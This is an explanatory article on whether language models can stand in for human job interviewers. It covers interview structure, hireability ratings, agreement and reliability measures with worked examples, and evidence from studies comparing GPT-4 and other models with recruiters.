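# Can language models stand in for human interviewers? Agreement with human hireability ratings across cultures

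## Interview ratings and how a language model produces them

After a job interview, the interviewer usually rates the candidate's performance with a number or grade, which the employer uses to decide who goes through to the next round. Employers and researchers now also get such ratings from large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM receives the candidate's answers and scoring instructions, then returns a score on a stated scale. Whether that score can replace an interviewer's depends on the model, how good interviewers' ratings are, and how much of the interview the model receives.

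### Structured interviews and recorded ones

Two people who watch the same interview often rate the candidate differently. One may be stricter, may have noticed something the other missed, or may have a different idea of a good answer. Researchers who want to check a model's scores therefore usually have several people rate each candidate and use the average as the human reference rating.

Employers use structured interviews to reduce this disagreement. In a free-flowing conversation, one candidate may talk about a failed project and another about university, and the interviewer has to compare answers to different questions. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers on the same scale. The more careful scales are anchored, meaning that each level has a description. On a question about conflict in a team, a 1 might stand for an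 answer that only blames colleagues, and a 5 for one that explains what the candidate did, why, and how it turned out. Without such descriptions, two interviewers who saw the same thing in an answer can still give it different scores.

If any of this is missing, software does not make up for it. Johnny Campbell, who runs the recruiter-training company SocialTalent, says that AI scales broken interviewing instead of fixing it. His comment appears in *The Rise of the AI Interviewers*, a July 2026 feature from SHRM, the US-based association for human resources staff.

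In an asynchronous video interview, no interviewer is present. The candidate opens a web page, gets each question in turn and records an answer by webcam within a time limit. A person or a program scores the recordings later. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) used this format to interview 200 job seekers for a comparison of Indian and UK candidates. Each person answered an opening prompt such as "Tell me about yourself" and four questions drawn at random from a pool on work experience, leadership, personality, career goals, skills and behaviour in particular situations, with up to five minutes for each answer. Candidates could therefore get different questions, which makes these interviews somewhat less structured than a textbook structured interview.

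Newer products hold a conversation instead, by chat, voice or video. Some of the systems in the SHRM feature ask follow-up questions, rephrase a question that confused the candidate, or switch languages halfway through. Candidates may well prefer this, but follow-ups that differ between candidates bring back some of the variation that a fixed list of questions prevents.

### Hireability, impression and narrower ratings

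Hireability is a rater's judgement of how willing they would be to hire a candidate and how effective an employee the candidate would be. In the questionnaire that Rao and colleagues used, raters score statements such as "As a recruiter, I would be willing to hire him/her" from 1 to 5. Other statements describe the candidate as a likely effective employee, as "top-notch" and as an "excellent" asset. The statements are nearly paraphrases of one another, so averaging their scores evens out quirks of wording but adds little new information about the candidate.

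Positive impression is a judgement of how well and how competently the candidate came across in the interview. One of its three statements is "The interviewee looked competent"; the other two concern the quality of the performance and the impression the person gave. Hireability is a judgement about the candidate's future in the job, so a rater can find someone charming in the interview and still consider them a poor hire.

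The remaining two qualities in the study, self-promotion and storytelling, describe what candidates do with their answers. Self-promotion is the attempt to win respect for one's abilities rather than just to be liked. Its four statements cover behaviours such as talking proudly about one's education or making people aware of one's accomplishments. A high score is not obviously good, since some interviewers admire self-promotion and others find it off-putting. Storytelling means answering a question about past behaviour with a narrative that covers the situation, the task, what the candidate did and what came of it. Its single statement is about whether the story was clear and concise.

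Hireability and positive impression are overall judgements, unlike ratings of a single competence, such as planning or customer service, or a single personality trait, such as conscientiousness. A rater scoring a competence can point to the part of the answer that earned the score. Rating a trait requires more inference, because the rater must judge how somebody behaves in general from a few minutes of talk. An overall judgement combines many such impressions, and each rater decides how much weight to give each one, usually without saying so. Two interviewers can therefore agree that a candidate is technically strong but a weak communicator, and still disagree about hiring them. Good agreement on one kind of rating does not guarantee good agreement on another.

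In *Agentic AI for Human Resources*, Yuksel, Anees and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial system from their company, aiXplain, that produces these narrower ratings. An LLM first reads the job description and writes a rubric for that job, often with 12 to 20 dimensions and a definition for each level. The system then rates the candidate Low, Medium or High on every dimension and must justify each rating with evidence. It assesses the candidate's overall readiness for the role only after it has made these ratings. The evidence includes CVs and notes from HR staff as well as interview transcripts, so the ratings are not based on the interview alone.

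### From recording to score

The procedure of Rao and colleagues is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper first transcribed the recorded answers. The team checked 30% of the transcripts by hand and found that most errors involved names. Speech recognisers also tend to do worse on some accents, and smaller errors may have remained.

The researchers then replaced names, cities, universities and organisations with placeholders such as "Person X" and "City Y". This hides some obvious clues to who the candidate is and deletes many of the words that the recogniser got wrong. But it also removes information that a human interviewer who heard the original answer would have had. For example, an answer about running a team at a well-known hospital becomes an answer about running a team at some organisation.

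The transcript then goes to the model with a prompt, which is a written instruction. The researchers instructed the model to act as a recruiter making hiring decisions and not to speculate about the candidate's identity or background. The setting was a first-round interview for a generic role with no job title. The prompt then defined the four qualities, listed the statements belonging to each, and gave the scale from 1 to 5. Researchers call scoring zero-shot when the prompt contains instructions but no rated examples and the model has had no training on the task.

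An LLM writes its reply, including the score for each statement, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and where the form calls for a score, nearly all the probability should fall on the digits 1 to 5. The software then either picks the most likely digit or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities. With random draws, the same transcript can get a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. Unless the prompt includes other candidates, the model also cannot compare a candidate with the previous three, as many interviewers do.

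The last step is to average the ratings. If the four hireability statements get 3, 2, 3 and 3, the hireability score is 2.75. Rao and colleagues did this separately for two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Flash 1.5, both of which their makers have since replaced.

Other designs skip the scale and ask for an order. Yuksel and colleagues also have their LLM rank small groups, typically five to ten candidates, from strongest to weakest. A group of K candidates yields K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so one ranking of ten people contains 45. To merge many overlapping rankings into one list they fit a Plackett–Luce model, which assumes that each candidate *i* has a hidden strength *u*ᵢ. The chance that candidate *i* comes first in a group is

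exp(*u*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over everyone in the group. The same rule then applies to second place among those who remain, and so on down. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed rankings most probable. The result shows who did better than whom, but not whether anybody was good enough to hire.

### What the transcript leaves out

A transcript records the words but not the tone and loudness of voice, facial expression, gesture, eye contact, speed of speech or length of pauses. This may not matter much for storytelling, but it matters a good deal for positive impression, which the definition in Rao and colleagues' prompt describes as an impact "influenced by non-verbal behavior". The model had to score whether somebody "looked competent" from the transcript alone, so its score will reflect whatever in the wording goes with seeming competent.

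If the human raters watched the video and the model read the transcript, a gap between their scores may come from the different evidence rather than from worse judgement on either side. In a fair comparison, both get the same material, or the study at least reports that the material differed.

The restriction to text is often a choice. GPT-4o can handle speech and images, and Gemini Flash 1.5 can accept audio and video files, but the study gave both models only transcripts. The aiXplain system combines an LLM's reading of the text with the output of separate programs that analyse facial expression, vocal tone and body language. Employers seem to want this broader analysis. Resume.org, a résumé-building company, surveyed 1,399 US workers in August 2025. Among companies that used AI for interviews, 66% analysed the candidate's language and 59% analysed tone or body language, according to HR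 Tech Feed's *Survey*.

Adding sound and video does not necessarily improve the ratings, though, because they also reveal the candidate's accent, age, skin colour and webcam quality, none of which a placeholder can hide. Rao and colleagues expect that tone and body language could widen cultural differences in the scores.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that an LLM "works" as an interviewer can mean quite different things.

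Standing in for a human interviewer may mean giving the scores people give. To test this, researchers compare a model's scores with human reference ratings of the same candidates, and the result depends heavily on how they count agreement. Yuksel and colleagues report that 87% of their system's ratings fell within one level of those of human experts. The scale has only three levels, Low, Medium and High, so in the other 13% of cases one side gave Low and the other gave High. A system that rated every candidate Medium would score 100% on this measure.

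They may mean instead that the model measures the intended quality. Agreement with people does not establish this, because people and models can make the same mistake. If interviewers give extra credit for polished English in a job that hardly needs it, a model that copies them will do so too, and agreement will be high. Better evidence comes from changing something that should not affect the score, such as a name, and checking that the score stays the same, or from changing something that should affect it and checking that the score changes. Model scores alone cannot show this either. Rao and colleagues collected no human ratings, and they acknowledge that some of the score differences they found could reflect real differences in performance.

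Or they may mean that the model picks people who go on to do well in the job, which is what most employers care about. This is called criterion validity, and testing it requires later data such as performance reviews or how long people stay. The aiXplain design includes a module that feeds such data back into the scoring, but the 87% figure measures agreement with experts, not success at work. Outcome data are also incomplete, because an employer never learns how the rejected candidates would have done.

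None of these claims implies the others. Human interviewers make mistakes in predicting job performance, so a model that matched their ratings perfectly would repeat those mistakes, and one that disagreed with them might predict better. An employer who wants to save interviewers' time without changing who gets hired mainly needs evidence that the model agrees with them. An employer who wants better hires needs data on job outcomes, which a vendor's high agreement figure doesn't provide.

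### How many employers use AI in interviews

Employers face pressure to automate. For the *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026*, Hogarth and McCartney (2026) surveyed more than 1,000 HR professionals on behalf of the CIPD, the UK's professional body for human resources. 58% of employers reported a rise in applications from unsuitable candidates, while 33% reported a rise in applications from suitable ones.

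It is much less clear how many employers have responded by letting AI score interviews. SHRM surveyed its panel of HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026* and found that 39% of organisations used AI somewhere in HR and 27% used it in recruiting, mostly for routine work such as reading résumés and scheduling interviews. The share that used it to score interviews must therefore have been below 27%. The Global Recruiter's *AI Job Interviews Prove Unpopular* (2026) cites a higher CIPD figure of 44% of organisations, but this also covers recruitment as a whole. The Institute of Student Employers' *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025) reports that UK employers of students and graduates still relied almost entirely on people for in-person interviews in late 2025.

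Companies that sell hiring software report much higher figures. One of them, Greenhouse, polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. According to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026), 52% of employers had already introduced structured AI interviews, and 73% either had or planned to within a year. Some of the gap from SHRM's 27% may reflect real growth over eleven months in a reportedly fast-moving market, but some surely comes from differences in who answered and what they took "AI interview" to mean. None of these surveys separately counts employers who have an LLM score the answers. Together, they suggest that by 2026 AI interviewing is past the experimental stage, especially in high-volume hiring of frontline staff and graduates, where SHRM reports the strongest adoption. The share of employers relying on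 model-written scores is probably well below the headline figures.

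## How agreement between raters is measured

Researchers who compare a model's scores with human ones usually report one or two measures of agreement, and their choice can affect whether the agreement looks strong or weak. Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges*, had people and several LLMs rate 70 summaries of staff survey comments from 1 to 3 for how well their parts fitted together. People and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 gave the same rating 79% of the time, but on the same ratings Cohen's kappa was 0.41, Spearman's correlation was 0.62, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60, which is low by the paper's rule of thumb.

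### Getting the order right and getting the level right

Suppose human raters give four candidates the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4. Model A gives the same candidates 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it ranks them correctly but scores each one a point too high. Model B gives them 2, 4, 1 and 3. Its average equals the human average, but its order is useless because it ranks the second-weakest candidate first and the second-strongest last.

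An employer who always invites the best two candidates can use Model A as it is, because this requires only rank agreement, meaning that two raters put candidates in the same order. An employer who invites everyone who scores at least 3 also needs absolute agreement, meaning that two raters give the same candidates the same scores. This employer would invite two people using the human scores but three using Model A's.

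Correlations measure only the order and relative spacing of scores. Write *h*ᵢ for the human score of candidate *i*, *m*ᵢ for the model's score, and *h̄* and *m̄* for the two averages. Pearson's correlation is

*r* = Σ(*h*ᵢ − *h̄*)(*m*ᵢ − *m̄*) / √[Σ(*h*ᵢ − *h̄*)² × Σ(*m*ᵢ − *m̄*)²].

The correlation runs from −1 to 1. The formula subtracts each rater's average and divides by each rater's spread, so the correlation stays the same if we add a point to every score or squeeze all the model's scores into the range from 2.9 to 3.1. Model A has a correlation of 1 and Model B has a correlation of 0.

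Spearman's correlation is Pearson's formula applied to ranks. If no candidates tie, it simplifies to 1 − 6Σ*d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d*ᵢ is the difference between candidate *i*'s two ranks and *n* is the number of candidates. Using ranks helps when a rater's scale is uneven, for example when the step from 4 to 5 is much harder to earn than the step from 2 to 3. However, swapping two neighbours in the ranking has the same effect whether their scores were almost equal or far apart.

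Kendall's tau counts pairs of candidates. If the two raters put *C* pairs in the same order and *D* pairs in opposite orders, then

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

If there are no ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs that both raters put in the same order, so a tau of 0.6 means they agree on 80% of pairs. Model B orders three of the six pairs correctly, so its tau is 0, which is what random guessing would give on average. Ties are common on a five-point scale, and they make this interpretation only approximate. Like the other two correlations, tau does not change when a model rates everyone too high or too low by the same amount.

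### Measures that also count differences in level

The intraclass correlation (ICC) splits the variation in a set of ratings into parts. Let *V* be the variance between candidates, *L* the variance between the raters' average levels, and *E* what remains, such as one rater's dislike of one particular answer. For a single rater's scores there are two forms:

ICC (consistency) = *V* / (*V* + *E*)

ICC (absolute) = *V* / (*V* + *L* + *E*).

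For the human raters and Model A, the four candidates' averages are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, which have a variance of 1.67. The two raters' averages are 2.5 and 3.5, with a variance of 0.5, and nothing remains over. The consistency ICC is therefore 1 and the absolute ICC is 1.67 / (1.67 + 0.5) = 0.77. (When *E* is above zero, the estimates of *V* and *L* need a small correction for it.)

Both forms of the ICC depend on how much the candidates in the sample differ. If their quality has a variance of 1 and the raters' error has a variance of 0.5, the consistency ICC is 0.67. On a shortlist where the variance in quality is only 0.5, the same error variance gives an ICC of 0.5. Correlations also shrink when candidates are more alike, so a figure from a very mixed group of volunteers may not hold for an employer's finalists.

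An ICC is also an estimate of reliability, which is how far scores repeat when the same candidate is rated again or by another rater. An average over several raters is more reliable than one rater's score, so readers need to know which of the two an ICC describes. If single raters have reliability *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). In *Emphasizing the Communal Demands of a Leader Role*, a study of women's job interviews, four trained raters reached an ICC of 0.82, reported as the consistency form for the mean of four raters. That corresponds to about 0.53 for a single rater. However, each rater scored only half of the interviewees, which works out at two ratings per person, and the formula gives 0.69 for a mean of two.

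*Ill-structured measurement designs in organizational research* (2008) uses a mock example to show how Pearson correlations and ICCs can give misleading results when candidates share some raters but not others. It proposes a different estimator, G(*q*,*k*), for those cases. In *The Structured Employment Interview*, Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014) looked at 104 interviews from research published between 1997 and 2010 and found that only 13% were described as having the same interviewer or interviewers for all candidates.

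Cohen's kappa starts from the percentage of identical scores and subtracts what two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the Amazon study, 79% agreement and a kappa of 0.41 imply chance agreement of about 64%, presumably because most summaries got the same grade. Kappa's weakness is that when nearly every candidate gets a 3, chance agreement is so high that even a few disagreements can make kappa low.

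Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as wrong as a 1 against a 5. Model A never gives the human score and so gets −0.23, below chance. Weighted kappa allows for near misses:

κ(weighted) = 1 − Σ*w*ᵢⱼ*P*ᵢⱼ / Σ*w*ᵢⱼ*Q*ᵢⱼ.

Here *P*ᵢⱼ is the share of candidates who got score *i* from one rater and *j* from the other, and *Q*ᵢⱼ is the share expected if each rater assigned scores at random, giving each score as often as they usually do. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is the penalty for the gap between *i* and *j*, often (*i* − *j*)². Model A's weighted kappa is 0.71 with these weights but would be different with others, so a weighted kappa means little unless the researchers state which weights they used.

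Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and copes with missing ratings. Its formula is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between scores for the same candidate and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between scores drawn at random from the whole pool. For numerical scores, disagreement is usually the squared difference. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha mixes all kinds of disagreement together, so a low value could come from a strict rater, an erratic one or a badly explained scale.

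Finally, R-squared on raw predictions treats the human scores as the target:

R² = 1 − Σ(*h*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)² / Σ(*h*ᵢ − *h̄*)².

An R² of 0 means the model does no better than giving everyone the human average, and a negative value means it does worse. Some papers use "R²" for the squared correlation instead. For Model A, the squared correlation is 1, but R² on its raw predictions is 0.20, because a one-point shift is large relative to the spread of the four candidates' human ratings. A low R² can mean either that a model ranks candidates in the wrong order or only that its scores are shifted by a constant, which a developer could subtract.

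| Measure | Model A (2, 3, 4, 5) | Model B (2, 4, 1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, Spearman and Kendall | 1 | 0 |
| ICC, consistency, single rater | 1 | 0 |
| ICC, absolute, single rater | 0.77 | 0 |
| Weighted kappa, squared weights | 0.71 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| R² on raw predictions | 0.20 | −1 |

Model B's alpha is slightly above zero only because the sample is tiny. The correlation, plus the average and spread of each set of scores, gives most of the information in the table, but many papers report only the correlation.

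### When the model is stricter with one group

All these measures pool the candidates, which can hide unequal treatment of different groups. Suppose human raters give three candidates in Group 1 the scores 2, 3 and 4, and do the same in Group 2. The model matches the human scores exactly for Group 1 but scores each candidate in Group 2 one point lower.

A high correlation can hide unequal treatment of groups. Here the pooled correlation is 0.85 and the correlation within each group is 1. But with a pass mark of 3, two of the three candidates in Group 1 pass and only one of the three in Group 2 does, although the human raters would have passed two from each. Measures of absolute agreement can hide this too. The absolute ICC for these six candidates is 0.76, almost the same as the 0.77 of Model A, which treated everybody alike.

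A rater who scores one group higher or lower than another at the same level of performance shows differential rater functioning. Researchers can look for it in a model by fitting this equation:

model score = *a*(group) + *b*(group) × human score + error.

In the example, *b* is 1 for both groups, while *a* is 0 for Group 1 and −1 for Group 2. A difference in *a* alone gives every candidate in one group the same bonus or penalty relative to the other group. A difference in *b* means that the model separates strong from weak candidates less sharply in one group. If Group 2 had *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.5, human scores of 2, 3 and 4 would become 2.5, 3 and 3.5. The group's average would still match the human average of 3, but its best candidate would fall below a pass mark of 4.

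The equation uses the human score as a stand-in for performance, which causes two problems. If the human raters were unfair to Group 2 and the model copies them, *a* and *b* will be equal across groups and the unfairness will not show. Human scores also contain random error, which can make an unbiased model look biased. Suppose Group 1 performs one point better on average, the human scores have a reliability of 0.64 within each group, and the model rates true performance without bias. Among candidates with the same human score, those from Group 1 will get about 0.36 points more from the model, because candidates from the stronger group are more likely to have received a human score below their true performance. Researchers therefore need to know how reliable the human scores are before they attribute a difference to the model.

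### How well interviewers agree with each other

Interviewers agree much more when they have seen the same interview. *Employment Interview Reliability* (Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch, 2013) combined 125 reliability estimates covering 32,428 people. The average reliability was 0.74 for interviewers on the same panel and 0.44 for those who met the candidate separately.

The gap arises because panel members can differ only in how they judge what they all saw, while separate interviews bring in more kinds of error. The candidate may also get different questions, answer them differently or have a better day. Kreiter, O'Shea and colleagues (2018), in *A meta-analytic perspective on the valid use of subjective human judgement*, call these sources of error rater, question and occasion, and argue that only a complete repeat of the interview includes them all. Their average over 33 studies of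 unstructured and semi-structured interviews was 0.42. This does little to confirm the 0.44 independently, because 28 of the studies come from a meta-analysis of job interviews by Huffcutt with the same figure. The other five studies, from medical schools, average 0.31.

The panel figure is usually the relevant one for comparing a model with people, because the model and the human raters judge the same recording. However, it may slightly overstate agreement, because people in a room together can react to one another, unlike people who score recordings alone. The figure for separate interviews matters to an employer who wants to know how much a single interview reveals about a candidate.

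Structuring interviews improves agreement between raters. Levashina and colleagues count twelve meta-analyses that favour structured interviews over unstructured ones, and call their greater reliability and validity one of the most consistent findings in the field. Conway, Jako and Goodman (1995) combined 111 estimates of agreement between interviewers and found that asking everyone the same questions helped more in separate interviews than in panels, which makes sense because panel members hear the same questions anyway. They also found that collecting several ratings helped when the ratings were combined with a formula, but found no evidence that it helped when people combined them by judgement.

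Interviews called "structured" vary widely, though. Levashina and colleagues checked the interviews in their sample for 15 components of structure, such as anchored scales, note-taking and interviewer training, and found about six on average, and about four in video interviews. A high degree of structure doesn't guarantee agreement either. Huffcutt and colleagues found lower reliability than they expected for highly structured interviews that different people conducted separately.

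### The ceiling that human disagreement sets

If human ratings are partly noise, no model can predict them perfectly. To see how large the effect is, write the human reference rating as *h* = *t* + *e*, where *t* is the part that would repeat with fresh raters and *e* is error unrelated to *t* or to the model's score *m*. Reliability ρ is then the variance of *t* divided by the variance of *h*. Since the error has no correlation with *m*, the covariance of *m* with *h* equals its covariance with *t*, and dividing by the standard deviations gives

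corr(*m*, *h*) = corr(*m*, *t*) × √ρ.

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so corr(*m*, *h*) cannot exceed √ρ. If a panel's average has a reliability of 0.64, the correlation can be at most 0.8. R² on raw predictions can be at most 0.64, because even a model that predicted everyone's *t* exactly could not predict the error in *h*. If the model's scores vary from run to run, the correlation falls further.

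The same formula gives limits for the meta-analytic figures. If the reference is one interviewer's score, a reliability of 0.74 allows a correlation of up to 0.86, and 0.44 allows up to 0.66. Averaging three separate interviews would raise the reliability from 0.44 to 0.70 and the limit to 0.84. Conway and colleagues reported upper limits on how well interview ratings could predict anything else, which were 0.67 for highly structured interviews and 0.34 for unstructured ones. If these are square roots of reliabilities, the reliabilities are about 0.45 and 0.12, and ratings from unstructured interviews carry very little information about the candidate.

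Dividing an observed correlation by √ρ estimates what it would have been without error in the human ratings. A correlation of 0.6 with the panel whose reliability is 0.64 becomes 0.75. This correction needs care, particularly in small samples. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) compared how 25 LLMs described their own behaviour with how 151 people rated samples of it. The reliability of the human ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.62 across the qualities rated, which capped correlations at between 0.55 and 0.78. For wordiness, the correlation was 0.40, or 71% of its ceiling, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70, and the correction raises the estimate without making it more certain. For guardedness, the quality that people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14, which is too far below its ceiling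 for noisy human ratings to explain.

The ceiling also has limits. A mistake that all the raters make counts as part of *t*, so a model scores higher if it makes the same mistake. A model trained on particular people's ratings may also learn their individual quirks, and can then exceed a ceiling calculated from how well those people agree with each other.

Disagreement among human raters also affects how high a model's correlation with them must be to count as good. If the members of a three-person panel correlate with each other at about 0.37, the panel's average rating has a reliability of 0.64. Another interviewer of the same quality would correlate with that average at only 0.49. A model that reached 0.49 would therefore be doing as well as one more interviewer, even though its score is far below a perfect 1.

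### Testing whether a model can replace one rater

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) leave out each human rater in turn and test whether the model or the omitted rater comes closer to the remaining raters. For numerical scores, they measure closeness as the square root of the average squared difference. Suppose three people give a candidate 3, 4 and 4, and the model gives 4. When the first person is left out, the model matches the other two exactly and the person is one point away, so the model wins. When either of the others is left out, the model and that person tie because they gave the same score.

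Over all candidates, let *p*(model) be the share on which the model does at least as well as the person left out, and *p*(human) the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. A *t*-test then checks whether

*p*(model) > *p*(human) − ε.

The researchers repeat this for every human rater and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters. The procedure needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 rated items.

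The allowance ε accounts for a model being cheaper than a human rater. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. At 0.2, a model can pass even if *p*(human) exceeds *p*(model) by nearly 20 percentage points. That may be sensible for a researcher labelling restaurant reviews, but there is reason to choose a smaller allowance in hiring, because the employer saves the money while the errors harm the candidate.

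Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. SummEval, in which experts score summaries from 1 to 5, looks more like interview rating than most of the other datasets do. No model passed on SummEval without rated examples in the prompt, but two passed when given four.

The same dataset shows that a model with a lower correlation can have a higher winning share on the test. Zero-shot, the small model Mistral had a correlation of 0.12 with the human scores but did at least as well as a typical expert on 62% of ratings. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 and did so on 48%. Calderon and colleagues partly attribute this to an uneven spread of scores. When most items deserve about the same score, a rater who nearly always gives that score will often be close to the other raters but show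 little about which items are better. Interviewers who rarely use the ends of a scale produce this kind of data, so a pass is more convincing alongside a decent correlation.

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) measure agreement across the whole panel. They replace one person's scores with the model's, recalculate Krippendorff's alpha and repeat this for each person. They then draw many random samples of the items to see how much alpha varies, and test whether the human and mixed panels agree to nearly the same degree. Their model passed on film ratings but not on PolitiFact, a dataset about the truth of political statements. Failing the test means only that the data did not establish equivalence, not that the model differs from people. Because the test requires nearly equal agreement, a model can also fail by raising agreement.

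Both methods need the same people to rate every item, and employers rarely work that way. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) drops this requirement. It repeatedly samples items, draws three human ratings for each, and replaces one at random with the model's. Disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, may rise by at most 10%. For example, if the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, the lower limit for the mixed panel is 0.56. The model passes only if the mixed panel stays within the 10% margin in at least 95% of the samples.

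The test covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, sound and video. When the models reasoned step by step, 71 of the 201 combinations of model and dataset passed, or 35%. With the best of up to five kinds of prompt for each combination, 95 passed, or 47%. The second figure is somewhat generous, since trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass. Results depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasiveness, which is arguably closer to judging the impression a candidate makes. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. None of the datasets consists of job interviews, so these results are weak evidence of how often a current model would pass on hireability.

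There is good evidence that the test works when a right answer exists. In one image dataset with known labels, it passed eight of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. Hireability has no such known labels. Also, when human agreement is very low, the model can hardly lower it further, and in simulations even random answers began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where the human alpha is at least 0.2.

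A pass cannot reveal shared mistakes, and checking the model against other models does not help much, because they may make the same mistakes. In the Amazon study, Claude 2.1 gave the same rating as Amazon's Titan Express 91% of the time, but the same rating as people only 79% of the time.

A model can also pass the test with all raters pooled but fail with some groups of them. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed with the whole pool. Omar and colleagues then ran the test separately for 13 groups of raters, defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Google's small Gemma 3 12B passed in every group, and the other three models failed with Latinx raters. An employer with candidates from several cultures would also have to compare the model's scores across groups of candidates, because a model can pass as a typical member of the panel while marking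 one group of candidates down.

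## Studies in which people and untrained models rate the same interviews

The most direct way to check whether an LLM rates interviews as people do is to give both the same interviews and compare their scores. The studies below use the model zero-shot, without training it on these raters' scores or showing it examples of them. An employer who pastes a transcript into a chatbot with some instructions is using the model in the same way. Most of the published results come from models that their makers have since replaced, including GPT-4.

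### GPT-4 and professional recruiters

Zhang, Koutsoumpis and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?*, analysed recorded interviews with 685 people who applied for a management traineeship at a fictitious company. Most of them came from Prolific, a website for paid studies, and each earned $7. They read the job post and then answered eight questions about their past behaviour at work, four meant to bring out extraversion and four conscientiousness.

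Four trained raters per candidate watched the answers and scored these two traits. Two professional recruiters per candidate, from a team of six, scored overall interview performance and four competences: communication flexibility, persuasiveness, quality orientation and development orientation. The recruiters presumably watched the recordings too.

The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 automatic transcripts instead, using a new session for each candidate. For the job ratings, they prompted the model to act as a recruiter and provided the job post, a definition of each competence and a note on which competence each question concerned. They also had it score "overall hireability", defined as how well the candidate would be able to meet the requirements of the traineeship, and compared this score with the recruiters' rating of overall interview performance.

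The human ratings took 31 people more than 1,400 hours and cost over €10,000, while GPT-4 needed less than four hours and €50.

Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with R² on raw predictions, which is negative when a model does worse than giving everyone the average human rating. GPT-4's R² was 0.53 for extraversion as judged by the trained raters, and 0.11 for conscientiousness. Both models had a negative R² for all four competences and for overall interview performance. The researchers conclude that this makes the models unsuitable for selecting candidates.

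GPT-4's result for conscientiousness depended on the prompt. R² was about zero when the prompt contained no information about the questions, and 0.11 when it stated which trait each question concerned. It rose to about 0.41 when GPT-4 scored four narrower qualities, such as diligence and organisation, and the researchers averaged the scores, the same method used for the human ratings. For extraversion, GPT-4 did best without hints, with an R² of 0.63. A zero-shot result therefore applies to the model and prompt tested, and a different prompt might have improved the interview scores as well.

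### Why the negative results are hard to interpret

A negative R² does not show that a model ranks candidates badly. Let *r* be the correlation between the model's scores and the human ones, *k* the model's standard deviation divided by the human one, and *b* the gap between the two averages, measured in human standard deviations. The formula for R² can then be rearranged as

R² = 2*rk* − *k*² − *b*².

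If the model's scores have the same average and spread as the human scores, R² equals 2*r* − 1, so any correlation below 0.5 gives a negative R². If the model's scores instead average one standard deviation higher than the human scores, R² cannot exceed zero, however well the model ranks the candidates.

Zhang and colleagues report averages and standard deviations for the two traits, so we can work back from R² to the correlation. GPT-4's extraversion scores had an average of 3.22 and a standard deviation of 0.55, against 3.08 and 0.83 for the human raters. With the R² of 0.53, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.75. For conscientiousness, GPT-4 had an average of 3.91 and a standard deviation of 0.41, against 3.76 and 0.42 for the human raters. The implied correlation is about 0.61, even though the R² is 0.11, which looks close to useless. For interview performance, the paper reports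 neither the correlation with the recruiters nor the figures needed to calculate it.

The recruiters also disagreed a good deal with each other. The average of two recruiters' ratings had a reliability of 0.56 across the five job ratings, ranging from 0.49 for persuasiveness to 0.64 for communication flexibility. That limits any model's correlation with that average to about 0.75. Two GPT-4 scorings of the same transcripts correlated at 0.83, which lowers the limit for a single run to about 0.68.

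A fairer standard is how well a third recruiter's scores would have matched the average of the first two. By the Spearman–Brown formula, one recruiter's scores have a reliability of 0.39. If we set the variance of those scores to 1, 0.39 reflects differences between candidates and 0.61 is error. The average of the first two recruiters has a variance of 0.39 + 0.61/2 = 0.695. Because both the third recruiter's scores and that average contain error, the mean squared difference between them is 0.61 + 0.61/2 = 0.915. The third recruiter's R² would therefore be 1 − 0.915/0.695, or about −0.32.

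A professional recruiter would also have had a negative R² in this study. The table shows the same calculation for the two traits, which had four raters per candidate.

| Rating | Reliability of the human average | R², one more human | R², GPT-4 | Correlation, one more human | Correlation, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.81 | about 0.75 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.77 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.59 | about 0.61 |
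| Interview performance and competences | 0.56 | −0.32 | below 0 | 0.47 | not reported |

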